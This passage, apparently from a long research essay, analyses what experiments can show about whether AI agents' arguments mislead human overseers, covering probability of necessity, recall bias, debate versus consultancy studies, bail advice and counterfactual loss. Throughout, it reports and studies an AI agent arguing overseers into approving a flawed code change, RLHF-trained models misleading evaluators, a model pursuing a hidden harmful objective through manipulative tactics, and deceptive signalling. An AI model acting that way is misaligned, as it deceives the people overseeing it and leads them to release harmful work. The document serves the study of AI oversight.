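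The counterfactual answer is more believable, but the survey can't show that it is correct. More than nine in ten Americans had already heard the news, so there was no uninformed group to compare with those who had.

A later survey had a better benchmark. YouGov interviewed a panel of about 6,000 Americans in eight waves, four weeks apart, in 2024. One wave was under way on 30 May, when a New York jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records. Researchers could therefore compare people who answered just before the verdict with people who answered just after it, looking only at those who had supported him four weeks earlier.

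| Method | Implied effect of the conviction on support among his existing supporters |
|---|---|
| Asking afterwards whether it changed their support | about +6 points |
| Asking beforehand how they would vote after a conviction and after an acquittal | −8 to −10 points |
| Comparing answers just before and just after the verdict | +1.5 points, not distinguishable from zero |

These methods measure slightly different things. The second compares a conviction with an acquittal, and the third compares a conviction with the uncertainty before it. A supporter who already expected a conviction might not react to it. But the verdict also had no detectable effect on supporters who had not expected a conviction.

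About 10% of Trump's supporters in the panel had said they would vote for him if the jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him. If they had predicted their own reactions correctly, the conviction should have ended their support. But by the next wave, even before the verdict, only about 66% of them still supported him, compared with 94% of those who had said they would vote for him either way. The gap did not widen after the verdict. Their answers seem to have reflected weak support rather than an accurate prediction of what would change it.

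These voters were making predictions, while an overseer would usually be looking back. Still, an overseer who says she would not have approved without the argument may, like the voters, be reporting that she was close to undecided.

### Accurate averages and accurate individuals

All of these checks compare averages, and reports can match the average even if most of them are wrong.

Suppose we ask the 500 overseers who saw the argument in the invented experiment what they would have concluded without it. Of the 350 who approved, 200 say they would have approved anyway and 150 say they would not. The 150 who did not approve say they would not have approved without the argument either. So 200 of the 500 (40%) report that they would have said "safe", the same percentage as in the group that did not see the argument.

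If every report is correct, PN is 150/350, or 0.43, as in Model A. But the average of the reports is also exactly right in Model B, even though at least 300 of the 500 reports are wrong. In Model B, only 50 of the 350 approvers would have approved without the argument, so at least 150 of the 200 who said they would have approved anyway are mistaken. All 150 overseers who did not approve are also mistaken, because they would have approved without the argument.

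Comparing the average report with the experiment's result can show that some reports are wrong. If all 350 approvers said they would have approved anyway, at least 150 of them would be mistaken, because only about 200 of the 500 would have approved without the argument. But the comparison cannot identify which approvers are mistaken, because nobody observed the verdict each would have given without the argument. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the answers as a measure of what people believe about an effect, and do not claim that each person's answer is accurate.

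Researchers can make the check stricter by applying it to smaller groups, as the Trump panel did with supporters who predicted that they would leave him. Suppose some overseers say that the argument decided their verdict. If they approve similar code without an argument at least as often as other overseers do, their reports are probably uninformative. Even a group that passes the check could contain many individual errors that cancel out.

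### Remembering an earlier belief

A person's earlier belief, unlike Y(0), can be recorded at the time and compared with what she later remembers. Wolfe and Williams (2018) did this in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, using psychology students' beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children.

Students rated their belief on a nine-point scale at the start of a semester, and the researchers invited those with fairly strong views on either side. Between 6 and 11 weeks later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words that argued for one side. The students then rated their belief again and tried to recall their original rating. The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117.

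In the table, 1 is the extreme of the student's original side and 9 is the extreme of the other side.

| | Original belief | Belief after reading | Recalled original belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing text, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Opposing text, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Agreeing text, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Agreeing text, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

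Students who read an opposing text moved about 1.8 points towards the other side on average. They remembered their original belief as much closer to their new one than it had been, so their recollections implied a change of only about 0.4 points.

Some of this error was probably ordinary forgetting. Students who read a text they agreed with also recalled their original belief as about 0.4 points more moderate than they had reported. But the error was about 1.3 points after an opposing text, and in the first experiment nearly all of this difference came from the students whose beliefs had changed more. Students who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their original belief.

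Wolfe and Williams suggest that people reconstruct an earlier belief from their current one and their assumptions about whether it has changed. If so, someone who assumes her views are stable will tend to recall her present view as her original one.

### Questioning an overseer after an incident

If the flawed code change causes an outage and the company questions the overseers who approved it, recall bias could skew their answers in either direction, depending on what they believe by then.

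Until someone discovers the flaw, an overseer who approved the change will think it is safe. If her memory drifts towards her present belief, she will remember thinking this before she read the argument, and she will underestimate the argument's influence. After the outage, she knows the change was unsafe. The same bias could now lead her to remember doubts she did not have and conclude that she dropped them because of the argument. She may also want to share the blame. Wolfe and Williams did not test what happens when people learn that a text misled them, so this second effect is a prediction.

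If the overseer recorded her view before reading the agent's argument, that record would show what she thought at that point, but not what she would have gone on to conclude. Without one, investigators can ask her about events that leave traces, such as which files she opened or which tests she ran before reading the argument. If she says she had already inspected the faulty function, the review software's logs may confirm it. This would make it more credible that she would have approved anyway, since she had looked in the right place and missed the flaw.

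None of these studies tested professional overseers or AI-written arguments. The participants were survey respondents and students, and the topics were mostly politics and spanking. A professional reviewer might do better because she can reconstruct her reasoning from the code and her notes, or worse if she reviews dozens of similar changes a week and mixes them up.

To report how an AI influenced them, overseers also have to understand what it argued, and some participants in the study by Wu and colleagues misread the AI's response.

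## What can experiments establish about groups of overseers?

A company can learn a lot about overseers in general even if it cannot tell whether an agent's argument decided one overseer's verdict. A randomised experiment identifies any average that involves only one potential conclusion per overseer, such as the share who would say "safe" with the argument, and the difference between any two such averages.

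### Average effects

With 500 overseers in each condition, the 30-point average effect in the invented experiment has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Using this effect to predict what would happen if the company showed everybody the argument requires assuming that one overseer's verdict doesn't depend on what another saw. If people who read the argument repeat it to colleagues who didn't, the 40% approval rate among those colleagues will overstate how many overseers would approve without the argument.

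The same subtraction works within any subgroup defined by traits recorded before the random draw, but estimates for smaller groups are less precise. For a subgroup containing a tenth of the overseers, the margin of error on a similar effect would be about 19 points. A team that checks twenty subgroups should also expect about one "significant" result by chance, even if the argument has no effect.

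Experiments can also compare ways of presenting an argument. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics during the conversation. On average, their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface. The average would be the same if everybody moved about a fifth as far, or if 78% didn't move at all and the rest moved as far as they would have anyway, so it doesn't show how many people the interface protected. Since both groups talked to the model, the comparison also doesn't show what people would have believed without its advice.

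### The effect on overseers who choose to read

In ordinary work, overseers decide whether to open an AI agent's argument, and the argument directly affects only those who open it. Statisticians call its average effect on these overseers the effect of treatment on the treated.

In the invented records, half of the overseers opened the argument, and 90% of these readers said "safe", against 20% of non-readers. Combining the records with the experiment, as before, gives the share of readers who would have said "safe" without the argument:

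[P(Y(0) = 1) − P(A = 0, Y = 1)] / P(A = 1) = (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.60

The argument therefore raised approval among readers from 60% to 90%, an effect of 30 points. The raw gap between readers and non-readers is 70 points. The other 40 points arise because readers were already more inclined to approve.

The same method shows that 50% of the non-readers would approve if the company made them read the argument, against 20% now. This 30-point gain equals the effect on readers, but the two effects can differ. If the experiment had found 60% approval with the argument instead of 70%, the effect on readers would still be 30 points, but the effect on non-readers would be 10. A company deciding whether to hide the argument from people who currently read it needs to know the effect on readers, while one deciding whether to make it compulsory needs to know the effect on non-readers.

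### Accuracy

An argument that raises approvals may help or harm overseers, depending on whether the work is sound. Experimenters who plant a flaw know the right verdict, so they can measure accuracy directly. On the flawed code change, the argument lowers accuracy from 60% to 30%. Suppose the agent also argues for a sound change, and approval of it rises from 60% to 95%.

| Overseers judge | Correct without the argument | Correct with it |
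|---|---|---|
| only the flawed change | 60% | 30% |
| only the sound change | 60% | 95% |
| equal numbers of each | 60% | 62.5% |
| nine sound changes for every flawed one | 60% | 88.5% |

In an experiment with mostly sound code, an argument that halves the number of flaws overseers catch would still produce a large gain in overall accuracy. A team that cares most about missed flaws should therefore report accuracy on flawed and sound work separately.

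### How many overseers the argument misleads

An argument misleads an overseer if she would have been right without it and is wrong with it, and it corrects her if the opposite is true. If accuracy is a0 without the argument and a1 with it, then:

max(0, a0 − a1) ≤ share misled ≤ min(a0, 1 − a1)

These are the earlier bounds on PNS applied to right and wrong answers.

Suppose overseers' accuracy is 70% without the argument and 80% with it. The argument may have misled nobody and corrected 10% of overseers, or it may have misled 20% and corrected 30%. High accuracy with the argument narrows the range. If 97% of overseers are correct after seeing it, it can't have misled more than 3%.

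*What's the Harm?* (2022) derives sharp bounds on the share of people whom a treatment harms. The bounds tighten as researchers sort people by more recorded traits, just as the bounds on PN did when we sorted overseers by their earlier leaning.

### Debate and consultancy

Many experiments on human judges of AI arguments compare consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, and experimenters usually assign it a wrong answer half the time. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate, partly because consultants obscured the relevant evidence.

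*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4o. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

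| Share of judgements that were correct | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| After the exchange | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| After it, mainstream judges | 71.1% | 55.9% |
| After it, sceptical judges | 69.0% | 64.3% |

Debate's overall advantage over consultancy was 10 points, with 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 among sceptical ones. Only the mainstream result was statistically significant. The 10-point gap between the two groups has a margin of error of about 12 points, even if we treat every session as independent, so this is weak evidence that debate helps mainstream judges more. If the debate and consultancy sessions were otherwise comparable, up to 30% of the judgements might have been right after consultancy but wrong after debate.

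The consultancy sessions also allow a more informative comparison, because chance decided whether the consultant argued for the true answer or a false one. The table shows how often judges' final answers were right. The last row combines the groups that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for the truth | Consultant argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.6% | 49.3% |
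| Wrong | 74.7% | 18.9% |
| All sessions | 84% | 37% |

In at least 46% of the sessions, therefore, the side the consultant argued determined whether the judge ended up right. That figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The share could be at most 63%, or 60% if we sort judges by their first answer. Of the judges who ended up wrong after the consultant argued for a falsehood, between 74% and 96% would have been right if the consultant had argued for the truth.

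This is strong evidence of how much the argument's direction matters, but it doesn't show what those judges would have concluded without a consultant, because nobody answered twice without one. Some judges also moved away from the consultant's position. About 10% of those who started with the right answer and heard the consultant support it ended up wrong. The consultant may have made them doubt the answer, or they may have changed their minds for other reasons.

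Carro and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in the consultancy condition. The debate group started 10 points lower, which makes its gain harder to compare with the consultancy group's result. The debate group's final accuracy was 9 points higher, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

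Average accuracy changed little under consultancy, but many individual judges changed their answers. Given only the two accuracy figures, the bounds on the share of judges misled by consultancy are 2.5% and 51%. The paired answers show that 22.5% of judges switched from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right. If each judge's first answer is what she would have said at the end without the consultant, then consultancy misled the first group and corrected the second. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, so a company that relied on its overseers' confidence would have thought consultancy was helping.

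### When the AI chooses its own answer

In practice, an overseer usually works with a system that is right more often than not, which may lead her to trust it too much. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore tested judges with language models that picked their own answers.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban after chatting with GPT-3.5. A random half also saw AI-written arguments for both possible answers. That half got 73% of the questions right and the other half got 69%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 alone got 75% right. If the 73% and 69% are taken at face value, the bounds imply that the added arguments misled people in at most 27% of cases and corrected them in 4% to 31%.

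In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. A random half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Given these figures, the list could have misled people in 1% to 27% of cases.

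GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted all of them would have done slightly better than either group. Average accuracy therefore can't show whether participants oversaw the AI carefully or deferred to it. The confidence ratings are more informative, because participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong. Some wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support for its answer.

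This experiment also shows why subgroup results need care. In the first of two waves of participants, the list lowered accuracy from 74% to 72%, a statistically significant drop. In the second, accuracy was 74% without the list and 75% with it, and the two waves combined showed no significant effect.

### Evaluators and a model trained on approval

An experiment can also test whether training makes a model's arguments more misleading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve. In one test, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge answers about a long story. They accepted 41% of wrong answers from the original model and 65% from the trained one. If the two sets of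 judgements are comparable, then in at least 24% of judgements the freelancer would have accepted the trained model's wrong answer but rejected the original model's.

Later work weakened the claim about training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the stories had been cut so short in training that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the stories, so the trained model could learn to sound convincing but rarely to be right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people. The original human results still suggest that some wrong answers are much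 more convincing than others, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces the convincing ones.

### Advice to a judge in a working court

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied real first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. A risk-assessment formula recommends one or the other based on criminal history and age. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge would receive this recommendation. They could also calculate it for the other hearings, so they were able to sort all 1,891 cases by what the formula recommended. The percentages below come from their case counts.

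| Formula's recommendation | Judge required bail without seeing it | Judge required bail after receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a deposit | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation appears to have influenced some decisions, but the overall bail rate barely changed because the judge required bail less often when the formula advised release and more often when it advised bail. Agreement with the formula rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. The recommendation must therefore have moved the judge towards agreement in at least 5.6% of cases, and may have done so in as many as 30%. It may also have moved the judge away from agreement in up to 24.5%.

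Accuracy was harder to measure because, when a judge requires bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved if released without a deposit. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that an experiment can still identify how much the advice changes the error rate, though not the error rate itself.

The court's records show how many people the judge released who then caused trouble. The number of people the judge required bail from unnecessarily equals everyone who would have caused no trouble if released, minus those the judge released who caused none. Nobody knows how many people would have caused no trouble. But because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the share of such people is the same on average with and without the advice, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. This requires that the advice affect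 people's later behaviour only through the judge's decision. The advice did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

A company that rejects a code change may never find out whether the change would have caused harm. An experiment on such decisions could still show whether arguments make overseers more accurate on average. It could also give the lower limit on the share of overseers misled by the arguments, since that limit depends only on the difference in accuracy with and without them. It could not give the upper limit, which depends on the accuracy rates themselves. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the flaws, because they then know the right verdict in advance.

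### Recruited participants and working overseers

Random assignment makes the groups within an experiment comparable, but the participants don't necessarily resemble a company's overseers. Most of the judges in these studies were members of the public or freelancers working outside their fields. Such judges are suitable for studying how people might supervise systems that know more than they do, but their results may exaggerate how easily an AI misleads a professional code reviewer. Recchia and colleagues caution that the confirmation bias they found may not apply to expert judges.

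There is less evidence about professionals. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, concludes that AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far. It also finds substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice and how their responses vary. Those aids mostly supply predictions, so the review provides little evidence about how judges would respond to an agent that argued its case at length.

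Researchers can correct for some differences by reweighting subgroups. In the earlier invented example, the argument raised approvals by 70 points among novices and lowered them by 10 points among experts. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is 30 points. In a company where nine overseers in ten are experts, it would be −2 points. This calculation assumes that experts in the experiment respond like experts at the company, which may not hold if the company's experts are busier or have more to lose from a mistake.

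Excluding participants can also make a sample unrepresentative. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, after removing people who failed an attention check, finished too quickly, or were excluded for other reasons. A company cannot discard the verdicts of its inattentive overseers, and those overseers may be the ones who approve an argument without checking it.

How often the AI is wrong probably matters too. Judges who expect a false argument half the time have reason to be suspicious. An overseer who has approved hundreds of sound changes may be much less suspicious, so an experiment in which half the changes are flawed could underestimate how often she would miss a flaw.

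A more persuasive agent may also have a larger effect than the one measured with GPT-4o. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper by Recchia and colleagues, cites work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

A company could avoid several of these problems by running the experiment in its own review process. It could plant harmless flaws in a small share of real tasks, randomise which reviews include the agent's argument, and stop any flawed change before release. The overseers, workload and proportion of sound work would then be close to those it wants to learn about. It would have to repeat the experiment when the agent changed, and its overseers might become more vigilant once they knew some flaws were planted.

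## Which decisions about an agent need the individual counterfactual?

To decide whether an AI agent may present arguments to overseers, a company has to compare the average results of showing and hiding them, which an experiment can estimate. If a flawed change later causes an outage, the company may also have to decide whether an argument caused a particular approval. That decision requires the probability of necessity (PN), which the invented experiment can only bound between 0.43 and 0.86.

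Some policy choices need individual counterfactuals too, depending on what the company counts as a loss.

### Three ways to count the loss

Suppose the company counts one unit of loss for each overseer who wrongly calls the flawed change safe. The average loss per overseer is then 0.7 units if the company shows the argument and 0.4 if it hides the argument. These figures are the same in Models A and B, the two mixes of response types that fit the experiment equally well.

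The company might also think that causing an error is worse than failing to prevent one, and add one unit of loss for each overseer the argument persuades. The loss from showing the argument is then 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 in Model A and 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 in Model B. The loss from hiding it is still 0.4, because no overseer is persuaded by it.

Finally, the company might credit the argument with one unit for each overseer it dissuades, since those overseers reach the right verdict because of it. Model A has no such overseers, so its cost stays at 1.0. In Model B they make up 30% of overseers, so the cost falls from 1.3 to 1.0.

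| What the company counts | Argument hidden | Argument shown, Model A | Argument shown, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| errors only | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| errors and persuasion | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| errors and persuasion, with credit for overseers put off | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The models agree again in the last row because the charge and the credit together add up to the average effect, 0.3 in both.

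On these figures, hiding the argument gives a lower loss whatever the company counts, so the company doesn't need to know which model is right. But arguments may also save time. Suppose the time saved is worth 0.75 units per review. If the company counts errors and persuasion without the credit, showing the argument adds a loss of 0.6 in Model A, which is less than the time saved is worth, and 0.9 in Model B, which is more. The right policy then depends on which model is right, and the company can't learn that from the experiment.

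### Which losses an experiment can handle

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove which losses cause this problem. They call a loss additive if it has the form

loss = h(Y(0), Y(1)) + w₀(d, Y(0)) + w₁(d, Y(1))

where d is the decision to show or hide the argument. The terms that depend on the decision may each involve only one potential conclusion. The term h may involve both, but it is the same whatever the company decides, so it cancels when we compare policies.

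By their theorem, data identify the difference in average loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. The theorem requires a bounded loss and consistency. It also requires that, among people with the same recorded traits, treatment is independent of their potential outcomes and everyone has some chance of each treatment. The invented experiment meets these last two conditions because it assigns the argument at random.

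With two options and two verdicts, we can test whether a loss is additive without any data. For each response type, we calculate the extra loss from showing the argument instead of hiding it. The loss is additive if the extra losses for "safe either way" and "unsafe either way" add up to the same total as those for "persuaded" and "put off". The first total is zero for all three losses here, because the argument doesn't change those overseers' verdicts.

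| What the company counts | Extra loss, persuaded | Extra loss, put off | Sum | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| errors only | 1 | −1 | 0 | yes |
| errors and persuasion | 2 | −1 | 1 | no |
| errors and persuasion, with credit for overseers put off | 2 | −2 | 0 | yes |

The theorem requires an answer in every population its assumptions allow, so a loss that fails the test can pass under a stronger assumption. Koch and Imai show that with only two possible outcomes, every loss becomes additive under monotonicity. If the argument dissuades nobody, the loss from showing it is 1.0 when the company counts both errors and persuasion, as in Model A.

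With only two options, additive losses have little advantage over ordinary losses, which depend only on the decision and the outcome that actually occurs. Koch and Imai prove that each additive loss then ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss. For example, counting overseers who are persuaded and giving credit for those who are dissuaded is equivalent to assigning a loss of two units to each error.

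With three options, an additive loss can express new kinds of regret. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release, supervise or detain someone, and regrets choosing a harsher option when a milder one would also have prevented a crime. Similarly, a company might show overseers nothing, a neutral summary or the full argument. It could count a loss whenever it shows the full argument to someone who would have caught the flaw with the summary. An experiment with three groups can estimate this loss, because it depends only on the verdict with the summary. If the company counts the loss only when the overseer also misses the flaw with the full argument, the loss depends jointly on her verdicts with the summary and with the full argument, and the experiment can't determine it.

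### The dispute over personalised treatment

Researchers in medicine disagree about whether decisions should depend on individual counterfactuals at all. Mueller and Pearl argue that they should in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022). They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. As in the earlier trial with no average effect, the drug might affect nobody's survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If the drug also relieves pain, they say, everyone would accept it in the first case, but the second case would scare away patients who don't urgently need pain relief.

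In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) recommend that doctors choose the treatment with the best expected result for patients with the same known characteristics. By that rule, a patient who doesn't know which group she belongs to should take the drug in both cases, because it relieves her pain and her chance of dying is 10% with or without it.

Mueller and Pearl's main example combines a trial with records of people who chose for themselves. In the trial, 49% of men survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. In the records, 70% of men choose the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both for those who choose it and for those who don't.

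- Men who chose the drug and survived are 49% of all men. That accounts for every man who would survive if all men took it, so the men who avoided it would all have died with it.
- Men who avoided the drug and survived are 21% of all men. That accounts for every man who would survive if no man took it, so the men who chose it would all have died without it.

The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Women's trial results are almost the same, but their records imply that the drug saves 28% of them and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a serious risk that the trial did not reveal.

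Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor treats patients only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, these probabilities are 0.49 and 0.21, so they would go untreated and their survival rate would fall from 49% to 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud's *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the same objection in general terms. When the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the policy that uses counterfactuals.

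Doctors can also use the information in the records without considering counterfactuals. If a doctor asks each man which option he would choose and gives the drug only to those who want it, 70% survive. To find this policy, the doctor needs only the survival rates with and without the drug among men who want it and among men who don't. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) cites a more general result from Sarvet and Stensrud's later rejoinder. When a trial and records together prove that a treatment harms some people, they also show a negative average effect among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it.

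Dawid and Senn's other objection is that the probabilities of benefit and harm are usually unknown. Watson and Beckers reply that a decision may require only an upper limit on the probability of harm. In one of Dawid and Senn's own examples, the probability of harm lies between 0 and 0.12, and the probability of benefit is always 0.28 higher. Benefit is more than three times as likely as harm whenever the probability of harm is below 0.14, so the doctor should treat without knowing the exact probability.

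Watson and Beckers set the ethical objection aside. One possible reply is that a doctor may reasonably consider killing a patient worse than failing to save one. Koch and Imai report a companion result that preferences based on counterfactual losses satisfy a generalised version of the standard axioms of rational choice. Such a doctor is therefore consistent, but that doesn't show that patients should want a policy under which more of them die.

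Dawid and Senn's position is more convincing for decisions about whether to show arguments to overseers than it is in medicine. The patients a drug kills are different people from those it saves, and they may have a special complaint. When overseers miss a flaw, most of the harm falls on the software's users, and that harm depends on how many flawed changes the company releases, not on which overseer approved them. A company that cares only about those users can count errors and ignore response types.

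The company may also believe that it owes its overseers protection from being misled. Suppose the argument raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%, as in an earlier example, so that it misleads between 0% and 20% of them. If the company requires the argument to correct more than three times as many overseers as it misleads, the share misled must be below 5%. The experiment can't establish whether the share is that low. If the company only counted correct verdicts, it would show overseers the argument.

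### Decisions after an incident

After a flawed change causes an outage, most of the decisions the company has to make don't require PN. For example, it may have to decide whether to re-examine other changes that overseers approved after reading the agent's arguments. That decision depends on how likely those changes are to be flawed.

In the earlier invented figures, overseers approve 70% of flawed changes and 95% of sound ones with the argument, against 40% and 60% without it. If one change in ten is flawed, then 7.6% of approved changes are flawed with the argument and 6.9% without it. Overseers approve 75% more flawed changes when they see the argument, but they also approve many more sound ones, so an approved change is only slightly more likely to be flawed. The company can therefore decide what to re-examine without asking why anyone approved a particular change.

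PN is needed when a decision depends on what caused a particular approval. An overseer may defend herself by saying she would have rejected the change if the agent had not misled her, or a customer may claim damages from the agent's developer on the same grounds. Dawid and Senn's argument is less relevant here because nobody is choosing a treatment. Mueller and Pearl note that Dawid himself, with Monica Musio, has studied how to bound PN for questions about what caused a past outcome.

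Watson and Beckers offer a narrower range under an assumption weaker than monotonicity. They allow a person's response to be partly random, and assume that outcomes with and without treatment are independent once all their causes are fixed. Their "stochastic monotonicity" then requires only that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of the outcome. If the argument never makes an overseer less likely to say "safe", their formula gives a PN between 0.43 and 0.67 in the invented experiment. The assumption fails if the argument draws some overseers' attention to the flaw, and even if it holds, the range extends from below one half to above it.

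### Did the agent deceive the overseer?

An investigator may also want to know whether the agent deceived the overseer. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses Ward and colleagues' definition, under which one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe the proposition.

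The paper illustrates this with a game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. A target sees whether the signaller defends or retreats, but not whether it is strong, and wants to attack only a weak one. A weak signaller would rather retreat, but it defends so that the target will think it is strong. The signaller intends to prevent an attack, because if the target were certain not to attack, the signaller would switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak.

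For the code change, the proposition is that the change is safe. The table shows how far an experiment could check each part of the definition, including the two parts of the behavioural definition of belief.

| Part of the definition | Could an experiment check it? |
|---|---|
| The agent intends to cause the verdict | Mostly, by guaranteeing approval and seeing whether the agent becomes honest |
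| The agent's conduct changed this overseer's verdict | No, a model must supply the missing verdict |
| The change is not safe | Yes, if the experimenters planted the flaw |
| She acted as though she had seen that it was safe | Nearly, if almost everyone approves after seeing proof of safety |
| She would have acted differently had she seen the flaw | Nearly, if almost nobody approves after seeing the flaw |
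| The agent does not believe that the change is safe | Mostly, by rerunning it with different information about the code |

The test of intention requires the investigator to choose an alternative policy for comparison. The agent must also be able to adapt to guaranteed approval. If it keeps writing misleading arguments only because nobody has retrained it, the test will miss an intention that shaped its original training.

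Some claims about an individual overseer's belief are easier to establish than PN. Suppose a third group of overseers is shown the flaw, and only 1% of them still say "safe". Then at most 1% of all overseers would approve after seeing the flaw, so of the 70% who approve after reading the argument, at least 69 in every 70 would have refused if they had been shown the flaw.

It is harder to establish whether the agent's conduct changed an overseer's verdict. If deception requires only that the agent intended to influence her, she may count as deceived even if she would have answered "safe" with or without its argument. If deception also requires that the agent succeeded in changing her verdict, the investigator needs to know Y(0), the verdict she would have reached without the argument.

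The researchers could check every part of the definition by computer because they knew everything about their games. Their algorithm goes through each possible setting, such as a strong or weak signaller, and computes what both players would do. To apply the definition to a human overseer, an investigator would have to assume a model that specifies the possible settings and the overseer's response in each.

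A company can also try to prevent deception without deciding whether a particular overseer was deceived. The paper tested a training method that removes the agent's ability to influence the other player's decision. The agent stopped deceiving, but it also learned nothing useful in a second game where it could succeed only by passing on information. Banning all arguments from agents would similarly block any that help overseers find flaws.

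### Who is responsible for the error?

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) define blame both for adopting a policy and for a specific error. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a human.

A policy's blameworthiness is how much it raises the probability of error compared with an alternative, or zero if it doesn't raise it. An experiment can estimate this. In the invented example, the blameworthiness of showing the argument is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Qi and colleagues then reduce this number if the policy saves money. An experiment can measure the savings, but somebody has to decide how much they reduce the blameworthiness.

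They call a specific error "inevitable" if it would also have occurred had the human decided alone, and "avoidable" if not. The label therefore depends on an individual counterfactual. By this test, between 150 and 300 of the 350 wrong approvals in the invented experiment were avoidable.

Qi and colleagues counted 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones in a study of pneumonia detection from chest X-rays. They could count them exactly because the "doctor" was a stronger neural network, which they could run on every image, including those that the weaker network had not referred to it. Researchers could also ask a real doctor to read an image she had never seen, but her reading might differ from the one she would have given at the time.

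One proposed set of rules assigns responsibility based partly on what the AI should have done. If an error is inevitable and the AI referred the case, the human who decided it is responsible. If the AI did not refer the case, the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism are responsible, even if the human would have made the same error. They are also responsible for every avoidable error. The system's logs show whether the AI referred a case, so investigators can often apply these rules without knowing what the human would have decided.

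A company could adopt a similar rule for arguments and hold the agent's developer responsible whenever an overseer approves a flawed change after reading an argument that contains a false statement about the code. Investigators could check the statement against the code without estimating PN, but the developer would also be responsible for some approvals that overseers would have given anyway.
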